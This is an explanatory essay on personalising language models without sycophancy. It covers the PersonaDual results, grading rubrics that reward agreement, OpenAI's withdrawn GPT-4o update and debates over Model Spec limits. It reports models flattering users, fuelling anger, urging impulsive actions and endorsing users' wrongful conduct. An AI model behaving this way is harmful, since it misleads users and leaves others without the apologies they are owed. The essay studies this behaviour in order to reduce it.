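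The first bracket is higher for better answers within a mode, and the second is higher for the better mode. The average for the answer's own mode cancels, so A is the reward minus the other mode's average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and that 75% of the objective answers are correct but only 25% of the personalised ones. A correct answer then has an advantage of 0.75 in the objective mode and 0.25 in the personalised mode, while a wrong answer has −0.25 and −0.75 respectively. On average, training therefore makes the objective mode more likely for questions like this one. Because the marker is a tiny part of a long answer, Liu and colleagues also multiply its advantage by a factor greater than 1, so that the model learns faster which mode to choose.

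They tested the model on five sets of factual, scientific and mathematical questions, with profiles that were either relevant or irrelevant to the question. In the personalised tests, the model had to pick which of two answers a person with a given profile would prefer.

| Model, all based on Qwen3 8B | Objective questions, unrelated profile | Objective questions, relevant profile | Personalised questions |
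|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 46.0% | 53.1% | 70.9% |
| Trained for objective reasoning | 52.7% | 55.9% | 68.9% |
| Trained for personalisation | 45.1% | 50.3% | 75.0% |
| Two modes, chosen by a separate router | 51.6% | 53.7% | 75.1% |
| PersonaDual | 54.0% | 57.5% | 77.3% |

PersonaDual answered 54.7% of the objective questions correctly without a profile, and an unrelated profile lowered this by only 0.7 points. Much of its lead over the original model comes from training on this kind of question, since objective training alone reached 52.7%. The advantage of having two modes is clearer across both sets of questions, because neither kind of specialised training did well on both. The router chose the personalised mode for 34.3% of objective questions with unrelated profiles, compared with 62.0% for a version that relied on prompting.

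The gain from relevant profiles may not carry over to real users, because GPT-4o wrote those profiles to fit the questions and a real profile rarely matches a question so closely. PersonaDual also became less reliable in conversation. When a question followed an objective one, it chose the same mode as it would have for that question alone only 84.3% of the time.

A more serious limitation is that the profiles were built to be unrelated or relevant, not to contain mistaken beliefs about the answer. The results therefore show that PersonaDual can resist distraction, but not that it can resist sycophancy. The profile also stays in the prompt even in objective mode, so nothing prevents the model from using it. A developer who needs a guarantee would need to remove the profile whenever the model chooses that mode.

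### Fixing the content before adapting the form

A stricter method has the model answer without the profile, then rewrite the answer for the user without changing its claims. If Anna asks whether to fix her mortgage rate, the model first works out the costs, including the charge for leaving early, then shortens the answer to the four lines she prefers. The first step must still include any facts about her that change the right answer, such as when she plans to move house.

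Shortening could still remove the exit charge, so the developer should check that the verdict, figures and warnings are still there after the rewrite. The extra step also makes answers slower and more expensive, and it limits personalisation of the reasoning, because an explanation built around a year of sample payments may need calculations that the first draft doesn't contain.

Some evidence suggests that the form and content of a reply affect readers separately. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026), 804 people imagined themselves in a conflict and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. Some replies were warm and human-like, and others were neutral and machine-like. Endorsement made people feel more in the right, but the style of the reply had no significant effect on that feeling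 or on their willingness to make amends.

Training a model to be warm is riskier than rewriting a finished answer, because it can change the content as well as the tone. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite a 2026 paper in *Nature* by Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher, who found that such training can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy.

A system that uses a reward model to pick among drafts can check accuracy and safety first, so that a user's preferences don't outweigh them. In an invented example, one draft scores 2 for accuracy and 0 for how well it suits Ben, while another scores 0 for accuracy and 3 for fit. If the system adds the scores, the inaccurate draft wins. If it first rejects every draft that scores below 1 for accuracy, Ben gets the accurate one. When no draft passes, the system has to generate more drafts or give an unpersonalised answer.

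### What graders should mean by "supportive"

Training can undo these precautions if the grader rewards agreement. In the rubric experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, the instructions for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate their views" and marked down those that "challenge the user's position". Supportiveness produced the largest gap between a rubric and its opposite, at 6 points, about twice the average. After 10 training steps the average gap was 0.3 points, so a short trial run could miss the problem.

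A developer could instead define a supportive answer as one that acknowledges the user's situation and explains any correction kindly, and give no credit for endorsing a claim that the evidence doesn't support. This should reduce personalisation only slightly, because the model can still adapt its tone. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not test such a rubric. Even their opposite rubrics reduced inappropriate agreement by only about 1 point compared with a neutral judge, so rewording the rubric is unlikely to be enough. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also recommend checking human preference data separately for valid and invalid user claims, and rebalancing it where people rewarded agreement with invalid ones.

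### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT-4o update on 24 and 25 April 2025. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

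OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but wrote that "we don't have evidence that it broadly increases it". This was weak reassurance, because none of its release tests specifically tracked sycophancy at the time. Later experiments with SycoDrift and MIST found that sycophancy increased in every model they tested, though they used synthetic users and material designed to provoke agreement.

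The update had passed its automatic tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions.

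The developer of a personalised product should run the tests with memory switched on and all planned changes combined. They should repeat the safety tests with different user profiles, because fitting a reward model to individuals can make it worse at recognising unsafe answers. They should also decide in advance how large a loss of accuracy or safety would stop the release. Otherwise, good user ratings could outweigh the warning again. However, a strict threshold will sometimes block an update that most users would have enjoyed.

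### What users may change, and who decides

All these remedies require someone to decide which parts of an answer must stay the same for every user. *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2024) discusses who should set these limits. It pairs the benefits of personalisation with risks, because the two are often closely connected.

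| Benefit | Corresponding risk |
|---|---|
| More useful answers | Over-reliance on the model |
| Respect for the user's values | Reinforcement of the user's biases |
| More control over the model | Profiling and categorising people without consent |
| Empathy and companionship | Unhealthy attachment to a system that seems human |
| Better representation of diverse views | Polarisation of society |

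Their list also includes loss of privacy, malicious use and unequal access. They do not estimate how likely or severe each risk is, so a developer can't use the list to decide which limits matter most.

Kirk and colleagues propose three levels of control, in which a lower level can't permit what a higher one forbids. At the top, the law forbids material such as incitement to genocide, whatever the user wants. Developers then set their own limits on lawful content. One developer might let users align a model with far-left or far-right values, while another might allow only centrist positions. Users control everything else, such as reading level, style and what the model remembers. Most sycophancy is lawful, so under this scheme each developer largely decides how to limit it.

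OpenAI gives each rule in its Model Spec a level of authority. *Our approach to the Model Spec* distinguishes hard rules, which neither users nor developers building on OpenAI's models can override, from defaults, which they can. A user who asks the model to roast them should generally get a roast, despite a default against abuse, but the model should not help any user make a bomb. According to OpenAI, users and developers can override most of the Model Spec.

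In the February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the rules against lying, factual errors and sycophancy were at user level, below the hard rules, so a user could ask the model to set them aside (thezvi, *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*). That makes sense for fiction or role play.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, similarly combines a few hard constraints with many defaults that businesses and users can adjust. It tells Claude not to be sycophantic and not to encourage reliance that isn't in the user's interest.

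Under either arrangement, a model should not treat an inferred profile as a request for agreement. Kirk and colleagues distinguish preferences a user states deliberately from those a system infers, and do not assume that people would endorse the resulting behaviour on reflection. A sensible rule is that Anna can get a one-sided speech if she asks for one, but a profile drawn from her past chats can change only the form of an answer and the priorities behind advice, not the facts or warnings.

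### The dispute over firm limits

Critics of firm limits argue that they impose the developer's values on users. Kirk and colleagues describe the usual form of alignment as a "tyranny of the crowdworker", because the feedback typically comes from fewer than 100 people, who follow guidelines from a few developers. They give the example of WebGPT, an early OpenAI system that favoured Western and American customs when asked what a wedding looks like. OpenAI accepted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the withdrawn update, that one default couldn't suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's tests of value profiles also give this criticism some support, since people who put status and achievement first got the least well-matched advice.

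This evidence about customs, tastes and priorities is a good reason to let users change those, but it doesn't show that anyone benefits from a false answer about an exit charge. It is harder to decide whether judgements of people's conduct should be the same for every user, because a developer's fixed standard may just be the majority's opinion.

Supporters of limits fear that unlimited adaptation will isolate people in their own views and make them dependent on a model that always takes their side. Cheng and colleagues provide the best evidence for part of this concern. They gave 11 models Reddit posts in which other readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models endorsed the poster's behaviour in 51% of cases on average.

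They then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a model that either endorsed or disapproved of their actions. After eight rounds, those with the endorsing model felt about 1 point more in the right on a 7-point scale and about half a point less willing to make amends. The effects were larger in two experiments with imagined conflicts. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% apologised or admitted fault after a sycophantic reply, compared with 75% after a critical one. Yet people rated the sycophantic replies as better, trusted the model more and were about 13% more inclined to use it again.

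The experiments had no neutral reply, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people more apologetic. In the real conflicts, nobody had established who was in the wrong, so some participants may have been right to feel more certain. The imagined conflicts are better evidence that endorsement misleads people, because Reddit readers had judged the behaviour wrong. That standard is still a majority opinion, however. The models had no user profiles, so the study measures the effects of agreement rather than of personalisation.

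The evidence for dependence is weaker still, because Cheng and colleagues asked about people's intentions after one session but did not track whether they came back. Kirk and colleagues base their argument about isolation mainly on comparisons with social media and recommender systems. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's perspective. But when Jain and colleagues studied American students, adding the students' chat histories did not, on average, bring a model's political explanations closer to the students' views.

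Kirk and colleagues note that John Stuart Mill's harm principle could justify personalisation that harms nobody else. That defence is weaker for advice about conflicts, because if the model sides with the user, the other person may not get an apology. Cheng and colleagues doubt that the market will fix sycophancy, since users prefer models that agree with them, and suggest that regulators could require audits for it before a model is released.

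The case for fixed limits is convincing for facts, warnings and safety rules, but much weaker for tone or the values behind advice. On questions of conduct, a developer could require the model to explain the other person's likely perspective to every user, without requiring it to give a verdict. That would address the omission Cheng and colleagues found while leaving the judgement to the user. It is not known whether this would also reduce dependence, and finding out would take a trial that followed the same people for months.
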